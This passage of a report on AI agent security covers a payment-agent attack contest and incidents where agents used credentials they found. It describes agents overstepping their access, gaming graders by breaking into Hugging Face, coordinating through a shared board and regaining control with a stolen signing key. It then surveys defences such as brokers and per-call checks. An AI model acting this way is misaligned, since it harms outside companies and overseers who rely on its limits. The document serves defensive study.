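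Uchibeke's *We Ran a $5,000 AI Agent Adversarial Testbed* shows that the engine was running at both levels, so the two numbers don't compare results with and without it, although the paper describes 74.6% as the success rate with no authorisation layer. At Level 1 the engine made 586 decisions and allowed 581 of the transfers, because the policy permitted payments of up to $50,000 to anyone. The other 202 attempts never reached the engine. Seven of those succeeded before it was fully connected, and in the rest the model did not request a transfer.

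A win at Level 1 therefore broke no rule that the engine had to enforce. At Level 5 the agent had no permission to pay anyone, so an honest customer with a valid claim would not have been paid either. The contrast shows that the engine followed both policies, but it doesn't measure how much safer an engine makes an agent.

The contestants also chose their own levels instead of being randomly assigned to them, and Uchibeke notes that Level 5 attracted more persistent attackers. Some contestants realised that they couldn't win. On the contest's page at CTFtime (2026), one who had tried many approaches concluded that the server always refused because the agent lacked permission to make payments. Uchibeke replied that the only way to win was to get around the engine.

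The replay also ran Level 5 attacks without the engine, which the live contest had not done. Payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations, compared with none of 20,109 when the engine was on. This result doesn't measure how easily an attacker can persuade a model, because the prompt had told the model to call the transfer tool. Of the 5,362 payments, 3,683 went to the bank's own addresses. When the engine was on, the models often tried again after a refusal, but it denied all 9,385 calls.

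Level 4 provides more evidence about recited codes. The engine was on at that level, and 87.2% of live attempts won. Level 4 had the second-strictest policy and the highest win rate, although Uchibeke writes in his review of the contest that win rates fell as policies became stricter.

The same review's estimate that the engine denied about 70% of roughly 884 decisions at Level 4 can't be right. That would be about 619 denials, but *Before the Tool Call* counts 2,419 in the whole contest, 1,911 of them at Level 5, which leaves only 508 for the other four levels combined. Uchibeke's post about the 1,149 contestants gives a Level 4 denial rate of 15%, which fits those totals.

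### Whether disclosure made the difference

In the replay, Uchibeke varied only whether the engine was on or off. At Level 4, the history contained valid codes in both conditions, so we can't tell from the 79.4% request rate how much the disclosure contributed.

Comparing Level 4 with Level 3 doesn't solve the problem. The models requested a transfer in only 0.1% of Level 3 evaluations, but the two levels had different prompts and policies, and each attack ran at only one level. Uchibeke describes the gaps between levels as differences between whole setups.

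A direct test would repeat the 1,293 Level 4 attacks after removing the codes and the approved recipient from the history. This would probably underestimate the effect, because many contestants may have learned these details from the live agent and typed them into their messages, which the replay would reuse. A cleaner test would recruit new attackers and randomly assign each to an agent with or without the codes in its history.

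The live contest may have included a rough version of this test by accident. A contestant complained on CTFtime that the transaction history was empty at first. The contestant said the approved addresses for Levels 2 to 4 appeared there only days after the start, which made those levels winnable. Uchibeke replied that he didn't understand the complaint and asked for clarification. He had already told another contestant that nothing consequential had changed after launch and that his team had only added hints. If the complaint was right, comparing win rates before and after the change would give a rough idea of how much the disclosure helped attackers, although later contestants also had the hints and more practice. Uchibeke's accounts don't break the results down by day.

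## Agents that used credentials they found

The people who attacked Uchibeke's payment agents were all trying to get money out of them, but an agent can also use authority that nobody gave it while doing a job for an honest user. It may need a file it can't open, find a stranger's access token while looking for another way in, and try the token. The service accepts the token because it is a bearer secret. The person who exposed the token, the user who set the task and the company that runs the service may have no connection to one another, and may all have meant no harm.

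According to SC Media, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets published in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. An agent that searches public code can therefore find working credentials that their owners forgot years ago.

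### A missing file and a stranger's token

In May 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training needed a protein database file for a task but couldn't find it by searching the web. It reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. It then looked for the file there using a Hugging Face user's token that someone had already exposed on the internet. OpenAI describes the episode in its technical report on a later incident.

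Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this was a security test or that anyone had told the agent to use the token. The agent broke a role constraint, since only the account holder was supposed to act through that account. Hugging Face could not enforce this constraint from the token alone, because the token identified the account but not the program using the token. The agent could not have used a DPoP token without the matching private key.

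Later that month, agents in another research run found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and then a small web application. This time, the agents published through other people's accounts as well as searching.

Training may have encouraged this behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the later incident, it found that models had learned to probe their surroundings when the expected tools or web access failed. Some of these attempts completed the task and were rewarded whether or not the agent had permission for each step, which made similar attempts more likely.

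### The wrong company's credentials

Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test in May. Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the security of AI models, had asked Gemini to get information from a fictional company, without realising that a real company had the same name. The test environment also had internet access by mistake. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Gemini found credentials for two companies in public repositories and logged in with them. It got into the third by guessing a password, so only two of the three cases involved a disclosed secret.

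In a test like this, the model may be supposed to use credentials it finds. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which the model helps a malicious employee find private keys and reach a production database. Irregular says the AI companies' disclosures all stem from the same underlying issue, so Gemini was probably doing this exercise.

If so, it broke a domain constraint that allowed it to use the simulated company's keys only on the simulated company's systems. Irregular had given the models the target's name and the internal addresses where it should be. But these were only instructions in the context, and no software stopped a model from following the name to a real website. A network that allowed connections only to the internal addresses would have blocked all three logins, whether or not the model understood whose systems it was entering.

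Google says the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Stopping probably limited the harm, but the model had already logged in. It is also unclear what else the credentials could have given it access to. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that neither Google nor Irregular named the companies or the version of Gemini.

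Irregular disabled the exercise, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual checks. It also plans to recheck fictional company names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time. Google told the three companies and the authorities. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, stresses the importance of "training powerful AI models to act responsibly" in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Better training might stop Gemini from using such credentials, but anyone else who finds the exposed ones can use them until the two companies replace them.

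### How one credential led to others

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens as part of a much larger intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents without the safeguards it applies to its products, in a test called ExploitGym that measures whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. The Irish Times links Irregular to this incident too, but OpenAI describes it as an internal test on its own systems.

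Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the software that marked their work. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked.

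According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on 10 July. It confirmed that the tokens allowed changes on the site and posted them on the message board, where the other agents could get them.

To reach Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents had to combine the user tokens with flaws in the site's software. Those systems held more credentials. The table lists some of the credentials that OpenAI describes.

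| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it let them do |
|---|---|---|
| A user's login for a software-storage service | A public archive of pasted text | Store files, including further credentials |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | A public dataset | Create repositories and upload data |
| Temporary credential for one production machine | That machine | Read details of the machine and the work running on it |
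| Credential for an access-management tool | Hugging Face's internal systems | List about 54 connected systems and view the inventory of a server cluster |
| Key for the company's source code | Hugging Face's internal systems | Read private code and propose a change to it |

Within 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several clusters of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

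What an agent could do with each credential depended on the limits its issuer had set. When an agent tried to use the temporary machine credential to read about other parts of the system, the servers denied the request. The agents also used accounts on services other than Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that OpenAI counted four, each on a different service, and that two gave read-only access.

The agents had developed their own rules about permission. For example, an agent could post "HOLD" to ask the others to wait. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, an agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that there were no HOLDs and that nothing on the message board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face. It apparently concluded that it was free to check what they gave access to. But the other agents had no authority over that cloud account, so the absence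 of a HOLD could not authorise the agent to use the credentials.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found, less reassuringly, that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. The two accounts are compatible because an agent can knowingly exceed its authority without wanting to cause damage.

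Hugging Face eventually revoked credentials that the agents were using, and one agent then told the others that a token was no longer valid. Revoking a token doesn't keep out someone who has the signing key, the secret that a service uses to issue tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key for the package service in shared storage, where earlier agents had left it. They issued themselves a new administrator token and regained control of the service. The link between the two runs is easy to miss, like the link between the refund shop's Monday and Tuesday conversations.

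Two constraints should have prevented the intrusion. ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target program, but they worked only if the agents obeyed them. OpenAI's network controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but relied on a package service with flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

Before the intrusion, OpenAI had stopped giving new research runs a shared login for the package service, because agents had exploited it to gain administrator rights. Afterwards, it removed the service from that environment, restricted outgoing connections, isolated high-risk code more strictly and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. By OpenAI's own retrospective assessment, the current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

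These changes make it harder for OpenAI's agents to reach other companies' systems, but they don't make an exposed Hugging Face token less useful to other agents. A credential broker could have protected logins that OpenAI issued to its own agents, but not tokens that strangers had already published.

### A credentials file sent to an outside service

An agent can disclose a secret by reading the file that contains it, even if nobody ever uses the secret. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get a GitLab access token from a configuration file, which also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant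 read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service.

The credentials were disclosed rather than misused. The project's instructions directed the assistant to use the GitLab token, and TechRadar reports no use of the other credentials by the assistant or anyone else. The company still had good reason to replace those other credentials, because they could have given access to production systems and staff records.

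The task needed one value, but nothing limited the assistant to that value. When it worked in a new copy of the project that lacked the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs), which exposed more passwords. The assistant then reported that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them, but the values had already left the company. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says that agents don't retain rules between sessions, so reporting a leak in one session may not prevent the same leak in the next.

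TechRadar doesn't report what the company changed. It advises organisations to separate sensitive credentials from other settings, keep valuable passwords in a vault and monitor what agents can access. NordLayer has a commercial interest in monitoring, but keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have prevented the original leak and taken very little effort.

No single step in this case looks like a breach, because the assistant was told to open the file and normally sends what it reads to a model. In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security described a similar problem in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. One step approved a command because it looked safe, another published the output by default, and together they leaked secrets.

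NordLayer also found an employee who used a new credential to get around a restriction. The company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading internal documentation. The employee asked whether an API token would provide another way to access it, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted the MCP connection but not access to the documents themselves. This is weaker evidence of an agent exceeding its authority, because the employee suggested the workaround and may have been entitled to read the pages.

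### How often agents use what they find

Published incident reports cannot show how often agents that find credentials they have no right to use go on to use them. The reports describe some of the times this happened, but they don't count the times an agent found such a credential and left it alone.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That sounds reassuring, but it doesn't show what a model does once it has found a credential. Suppose that models came across real companies' credentials three times in 30,000 simulations and used them twice. The rates would be

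2/30,000 = 1 in 15,000 simulations

2/3 = 67% of the credentials found

With the same behaviour, a coding assistant that reads configuration files every day would have many more opportunities to misuse a credential.

The number of known cases also depends on who looks for them and who chooses to report them. Irregular found its incidents hard to detect because they usually occurred hundreds of turns into a simulation, in logs full of the attacks the test called for. It told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July, but Google confirmed them only in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's account omitted the total number of incidents. That account mentions one instance of a model obtaining publicly posted credentials, whereas Google later reported two.

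The Hugging Face investigations differ on basic details. OpenAI counts 14 working tokens in the discovery of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues count two. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and expect that some of the agents' errors remain. Under the agreed scope of their work, they did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

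The agents in that incident are a poor guide to how agents in ordinary products behave, because they ran without the usual safeguards and many had impossible tasks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and software could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But those experiments don't show whether a refund agent would use a supervisor's code it found in a staff note. The shop could test this by putting a dummy code in its test records, giving the agent refunds that require a code, and counting how often it uses the dummy one.

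## Keeping secrets out of the model's context

The shop can plant a dummy code in its test records to check whether its agent uses codes it finds. If the agent does, the shop can instruct or train it not to, but it is more reliable to keep codes out of everything the agent reads.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. OWASP reasons that the leak itself is rarely the underlying fault. If a leaked prompt contains a password, the developer stored the password in the wrong place. If it contains the rule for who gets a refund, the developer left an authorisation check to a model. Hiding the prompt would correct neither mistake, and OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the rules anyway by sending messages and watching the replies.

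Attackers who learn a transaction limit from a chatbot's prompt can exceed it only if the model is responsible for enforcing it. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily limit of $5,000, and warns that attackers who learn the figure can exceed it. If the transfer function enforces the limit, a customer who knows the figure still can't transfer more than that.

OWASP advises developers to move credentials, roles and permission structures into systems that the model doesn't read directly, and to enforce authorisation in deterministic software. For tasks that need different levels of access, it recommends separate agents, each with only the privileges its task requires. The shop could withhold the refund tool from the agent that answers general questions.

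On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list that keeps and widens the rule. The category is now called "hidden context exposure" and, according to the security company Invicti, covers any hidden operational context. SecureFlag's guide to the category tells developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context and to treat none of it as secret. The category fell from seventh to eighth in the order SC Media gives, but Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight of the ten categories moved, so the drop is weak evidence that the risk has shrunk. The wider scope matters to the refund shop because its customer got the code from a staff note in an order record, not from the system prompt.

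### Credential brokers

The shop can't delete every secret, because some services require one. To pay a refund, for example, it has to present a key to its payment company. A credential broker holds that key and attaches it to the request after the request has left the model. An agent that never holds the credential can't leak it, as agentgateway (2026), which makes such software, explains.

In the refund shop, a brokered payment would work like this:

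1. The model produces a tool call that names a service, such as "payments", and gives the order number and the amount. If the request format requires a key, the call contains a placeholder.
2. The runtime sends the request to the broker without the real key.
3. The broker compares the destination with the address registered for that key, and refuses the request if they differ.
4. The broker adds the key and forwards the request.
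5. The payment company replies to the broker, which returns the result to the runtime. The result enters the context, but the key doesn't.

Without the third step, an attacker could get the model to name the payment service but address the request to the attacker's own server, and the broker would send the key there.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker of this kind in a healthcare deployment. An audit had found credentials in start-up scripts, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The new design moves them into a small program that runs beside each agent. The agent sends each request to this program, which adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the response. The program also limits how often the agent can call, which destinations it can reach and how much data it can send.

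*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) sets out a more general design. It is an internet draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts are not standards; the IETF describes them as "work in progress", and this one expired on 30 September 2026. Sweeney has submitted a separate draft with its own way of keeping OAuth tokens from agents, so the field has not necessarily settled on one design.

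Hartman's draft allows three arrangements, which differ in what the agent holds.

| Arrangement | What the agent holds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The broker forwards every request | No credential for the service | Each call takes longer, and all calls stop if the broker fails |
| The broker issues a short-lived token | A real token that expires within seconds or minutes | The service has to support such tokens |
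| The broker lends out the long-lived credential | The real credential, until the broker has it revoked | The credential keeps working if revocation fails |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever services support them, so his preferred broker gives the agent a working credential. The runtime can keep the token from the model and add it to requests itself, as Codex does with its own key. But if the runtime passes the token to the model as a tool result, the context again contains a credential that an outsider may be able to extract and use. Hartman addresses this risk by binding each token to a private key with DPoP.

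In the draft, each request for a credential includes a written justification, but the software that approves requests must ignore it and decide from the agent's verified identity, the requested action and past behaviour. A false claim that a supervisor has approved a payment therefore can't influence an automatic decision. It might still influence a human one, because the people who approve requests of moderate risk see the justification. Hartman's claim that manipulated justifications pose no remaining risk if developers follow the specification seems too optimistic.

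A broker does little good if the agent can bypass it. Hartman wants network rules that stop the agent from connecting directly to the services behind the broker, and a credential store that the agent can't open. NordLayer caught a coding assistant reading passwords from a configuration file. A broker would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the file.

Putting every credential in one place also creates an attractive target. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. Attackers added a credential stealer to its software packages and, by one estimate, took more than 300 GB of compressed credentials. Hartman presents this as a reason to keep long-lived keys away from agents, but LiteLLM was itself a proxy holding keys for other programs, so the case equally shows the risk of using a broker. He would reduce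 that risk by separating the part of the broker that approves requests, which couldn't reach the credentials, from the part that issues credentials, which couldn't approve anything.

### Two small tests

Published tests of credential isolation are small, and the systems' developers ran them. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the product's sandbox and gave it access to one connector at a time. A connector stores a service's address and credential. The code can refer to a connector by name but can't read its contents.

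With the GitHub connector, the code sent a request that contained no credential, and GitHub returned the details of a logged-in account. The vault had therefore attached the credential on the way. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential either. OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to the connector, replied that the request lacked authentication.

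All 16 checks had the expected result. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. But Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that 16 hand-picked checks on two connectors can't provide a failure rate. They didn't try to manipulate a model or test what happens when a trusted service redirects a request to another address.

The second connector, for an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. The failed call didn't disclose anything, which is the safer way to fail, but a developer in a hurry might respond by pasting the key into the prompt.

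*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) builds the separation into a programming language for agents. For example, a program that needs the payment service Stripe asks for an identity and receives a handle. The program can't convert the handle to text, save it as data or pass it to an output tool. When the program makes a web request with the handle, the software running the program looks up the real token and adds it to the request.

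Kizito supports the secrecy claim with four tests, all of which passed. Some confirm that printing the handle shows only the provider's name, and that the program's memory holds this name instead of the token. The others check that a handle never carries an uncertainty score and that two handles share no state, which has little to do with secrecy. None of the tests involves a live model or an attacker. Turn keeps the real token in an environment variable, and its library includes a function for reading environment variables. A program needs a separate permission to use that function, but the tests don't check whether a program with that permission could read the token.

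### Reference IDs

A broker suits keys and passwords, because the model only has to specify the service. Invoices and customer records are harder to hide, since the agent has to choose among them and pass them from one tool to another. A reference ID is an unguessable stand-in that only trusted software can exchange for the protected value. It lets the agent pass on a document without holding its contents.

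*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) places a trusted gateway between the agent and its data. In the paper's example, an agent has to email an invoice to an approver. The gateway stores the invoice and gives the runtime an ID, such as INV_42, with a short summary (vendor A, $4.2k, due Friday). The model plans from the summary and puts the ID in its request. Trusted software replaces the ID with the invoice only when it sends the email, after a policy engine has approved that exact request.

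INV_42 is a readable label for the example. The gateway can generate a real ID like this:

ID = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that turns a message and a secret key into a string that nobody can predict without the key. Here the message is a nonce (a value that the gateway uses only once) joined to the identifiers of the session and the stored object. Because of the nonce, the same invoice gets a new ID each time the agent reads it.

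The formula does not use the contents of the invoice. This matters most for short secrets. If the gateway produced an ID by applying an ordinary, unkeyed hash function to a six-digit refund code, an attacker could hash all million possible codes and see which one matched. The search would take very little time and would never trigger the shop's lockout.

The gateway stores each ID with the caller who may use it, the session, an expiry time, the version of the object and the outside destinations that may receive the object. A reference ID is therefore not a bearer secret. A customer who copies one into somebody else's conversation cannot use it there, because the caller and the session do not match. The session token that the bank agent in *Aegis* copied into its tool calls was riskier, because it served as proof of a completed identity check.

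Ma and Schmid prove a confinement theorem for a strict version of the design, in which the runtime receives IDs but no summaries. An attacker who controls the whole runtime chooses two possible secrets, and the gateway stores one of them. The attacker can't tell which one it stored, except by guessing a valid ID that the gateway never issued to them. If they make q guesses while N valid IDs exist, and each ID is κ bits long, their chance of hitting one is at most

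qN/2^κ

With a million guesses and 1,000 valid 128-bit IDs, this is 10⁹/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The full bound adds a tiny allowance for the possibility that someone could tell the function's output from random numbers.

The theorem holds only if every read of protected data goes through the gateway and the gateway recognises every protected field. Only trusted software may exchange an ID for its value, and a failed attempt must reveal nothing beyond the refusal. The gateway and the data store must also be secure, since an attacker who took over either could read the data directly.

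Recognising every protected field is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet. Ma and Schmid tested a detector that read field names and the task's privacy instruction, but not the fields' values. It found 99.2% of 44,799 protected fields. The 351 it missed were in 117 of the 996 tasks, so almost 12% of tasks had at least one unprotected field. Marking too many fields did little harm in their tests, which suggests that a shop should protect any field it is unsure about.

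Under the theorem, the runtime can also see whether the policy engine accepted or refused a request, so a customer can still find the $500 limit by noting which amounts the shop refuses.

### What the summaries give away

An agent that received only IDs could do very little with a customer's email. Ma and Schmid used summaries in all their benchmark tests because many of the tasks require the agent to read text. Every summary is a declassification, so the strict theorem doesn't apply to the system they tested.

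The gateway writes summaries by fixed rules, without a language model. It keeps up to eight fields or list items, cuts each text field at 512 characters, and replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with temporary labels. To find out what sensitive information still reaches the summaries, Ma and Schmid made 122 pairs of records, with the two records in each pair differing in one sensitive place, and compared their summaries. The table shows some of the categories.

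| Where the two records differed | Pairs | Did the summaries differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Email address of the sender | 10 | No |
| Bank account number of the other party to a transaction | 6 | No |
| Name of the other party, in plain text | 6 | Yes |
| Message text within the first 512 characters | 12 | Yes |
| Message text after the first 512 characters | 8 | No |
| One of the first eight items in a list | 8 | Yes |
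| A later item in the list | 8 | No |

Overall, the summaries differed in 35 of the 122 pairs, or 28.7%. Within each category, either all the pairs gave different summaries or none did. The overall percentage therefore depends on how many pairs the researchers chose to include in each category, and it does not estimate the probability that a summary will leak a secret.

A second theorem covers the version with summaries. The attacker's advantage in telling two possible secrets apart is at most the sum, over all reads, of the distance between the two secrets' summaries, plus twice the small chance of guessing an ID. Under these fixed rules, the distance is 0 if the summaries are identical and 1 if they differ. If they differ in even one read, the bound is at least 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, because an attacker who can always tell the secrets apart has an advantage of exactly 1.

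The rules select text by format and position, so they may let a refund code through. If a supervisor's note begins "Approved, code 482913", the digits are within the first 512 characters and don't look like an email or web address. Unless the gateway misclassified them as an account number, it would include them in the summary. To prevent this, the shop would have to configure the gateway to exclude such notes entirely.

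Anything the summary omits stays protected, because neither the model nor another agent that finds the document's ID in shared memory can use that ID to retrieve the rest of the document.

### What hiding a secret cannot do

A broker removes the key from the request, but the reply can bring a secret into the context. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) examined 17,022 skills, add-ons that extend what an agent can do, from a marketplace of 170,226. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found. Programmers often print values to check that their code works. This output normally goes to a screen or a log file, but agent frameworks feed it to the model. Chen and Zhang also found that an attacker could exploit 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately.

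A broker that forwards every request can also filter the replies, which Hartman counts among its strengths. It can easily search replies for a key it already holds, but not for a password the service has just created, because it has no copy to search for.

Some tasks also require the model to read the protected content. To answer a complaint, the agent has to read it, and if the customer has quoted a refund code in it, the model reads that too. This is a serious objection to hiding medical records or legal letters, because a summary used in their place may reveal too much or leave out what the agent needs, but it is a weak objection to hiding codes and keys, since hardly any task requires a model to understand them.

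Misuse is a bigger problem, because a broker attaches the credential no matter who induced the call. If an outsider persuades the refund agent to pay them $400, the model names the payment service, which is the correct destination, so the broker adds the key. The outsider gets the money without learning any secret, which makes the broker a confused deputy. According to *Caging the Agents*, an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy but not to the keys. The proxy's limits on destinations, request rates and data size wouldn't stop one small payment through the usual service.

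Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own vault. They scored eight threats before and after adding it, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The highest remaining scores were 15 for connectors with too many privileges and 12 for instructions hidden in outside content. These scores are the researchers' judgements, but their reasoning is sound, because a key that can delete records can still delete them when a vault supplies it.

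Reference IDs can have the same weakness. If the shop replaces the supervisor's code in the context with an ID that the refund function exchanges for the code, the customer can no longer learn the code. But when they ask for a refund, the model can still fill in the ID. The caller, session and destination all match, the function retrieves the correct code, and the faulty check passes.

Preventing disclosure still limits the damage. An attacker who steals the payment key can use it from any computer, for anything it permits, until the shop replaces it. Without the key, an attacker who manipulates the agent has to send every payment through the shop's own software, which can apply the $2,000 daily limit and record each request.

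To prevent misuse as well, a broker has to check what the caller may do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker that does this in about 160 lines of Python. Each agent gets a signed token that works only for that agent and only for certain actions. When an agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token with the same permissions or narrower ones. The broker checks the token on every tool call without consulting a model. In the researchers' own scenarios, it blocked a confused deputy, a stolen token and two other attacks that succeeded against a default runtime. An attacker who takes over an agent can still do anything its token allows.

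### Which policy values the model needs to see

The shop can let the model see a value in its policy state if the check that uses the value would still work after a customer read it. Otherwise, the value belongs in software that the model can't read, and the shop may be better off with a different check.

| Value | What the model needs | How software checks or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company's key | The name of the service | The broker adds it to the request |
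| Supervisor's code | Whether the refund has been approved | The refund function compares the customer's entry with its own record |
| Approved recipients | A label, such as "original payment card" | The refund function looks up the account |
| $500 limit | The figure | The refund function compares it with the amount |
| Customer's role | The role, if it affects the conversation | The refund function reads it from the login record |
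| Result of an identity check | Passed or failed | The verification tool records it for the session |
| Threshold for a fraud review | Nothing | Separate software selects refunds for review |

Even if a tool compares the codes, a customer who types the code into the chat still puts it in the model's context. A separate form field could send it directly to the refund function, which should accept the code only from that field so that the model can't supply one. Better still, the supervisor could record the approval on the order, and the shop would need no code.

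The model doesn't need the list of approved recipients either. Most customers want refunds on the card they paid with, and the refund function can find that card from the order. This also prevents an attacker from choosing the recipient. If the agent has to mention the card, "original payment card" is a safer label than its last four digits, which were all Honan's attackers needed from Amazon.

OWASP's advice to keep roles and permission structures out of prompts seems too strict for a limit that software enforces. Customers can discover the $500 limit from refusals, and an agent whose prompt omits it will offer refunds that the function then rejects. The shop should, however, generate the prompt's sentence about the limit from the function's setting. Otherwise, if someone lowers the limit to $400 without updating the prompt, the agent will keep offering refunds of up to $500.

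A fraud-review threshold works better when customers don't know it. If staff examine every refund above $300, a dishonest customer who learns this will ask for $299. Keeping the figure out of the context stops the agent from revealing it, but a patient customer could still estimate it by requesting different amounts and noting which refunds take longer to arrive.

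## Checking the request outside the model

A credential broker adds the shop's payment key to any refund the agent requests, whether or not the customer is owed the money. The shop therefore also needs software outside the model that decides which refunds to pay. That software should base its decision on who is logged in and exactly what the refund would do, for example with this rule:

allow = order belongs to caller AND supervisor approved this amount AND money goes to the original card AND order not yet refunded

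The software reads these facts from the shop's own records. A customer can still talk the model into requesting a refund, but reciting a code or claiming to be a supervisor doesn't change the result, because the rule doesn't depend on either. Similarly, the tools used by Rory, the electricity company's voice agent, acted only on the account that the caller had verified.

### What agent frameworks check by default

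Many developers build agents on a framework, which supplies the loop that runs the model's tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The study distinguishes capability gating, which determines what tools an agent has, such as a refund function, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular call may go ahead with the values it contains, such as $400 to a certain account.

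All the frameworks provided capability gating, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. An attacker's account number has the right form, so it passes this check. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the actions and the scope of the key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied.

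To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and the account changed. The finding concerns defaults, so an agent built on these frameworks isn't necessarily unsafe. A developer can put the check inside the tool, as Quarkslab's testers did with their medical assistant, or add a human approval step. The study did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may have its own checks.

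The gap is most dangerous when attackers can easily manipulate the model. In a related sandbox test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for flagship models. These figures count attempts, not successful thefts.

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a control that checks each call before it runs. It denies calls that use a tool the policy doesn't list, a value outside an approved set, or an amount above a ceiling. Some calls also need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate denied the payout change and all 48 prepared attempts to bypass its checks.

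An earlier version of the check let through a call whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". The check tested whether the amount exceeded the ceiling, and that comparison returns false for NaN. The repaired version requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling. Moving a check into software makes it consistent, but an error in the code can still produce the same wrong result every time.

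The policy must also come from a source that no model can influence. If the shop had a model compile the list of approved accounts from suppliers' emails, an attacker could get onto the list by emailing the shop. ScopeGate would then approve payments to the attacker.

ScopeGate's published algorithm also doesn't check whether the order belongs to the caller. If the approved set contains every customer's card, one customer could trigger a refund on another's order. The refund shop would have to add that check.

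### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport is a specification for the kind of policy engine that APort used in its payment contest. A passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, the actions it may take and their limits. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke describes how the engine uses it to evaluate a tool call:

1. If the passport isn't active, deny the call.
2. If the passport doesn't list the requested type of action, deny the call.
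3. Look up the policy for that type of action, and deny the call if there is none.
4. If the passport's assurance level is too low for the policy, deny the call. The levels run from self-declared identity to checks of government documents and bank statements.
5. Test the policy's rules in turn, and deny the call if it breaks one.
6. If the passport requires human approval, refer the call to a person.
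7. Otherwise, allow the call.

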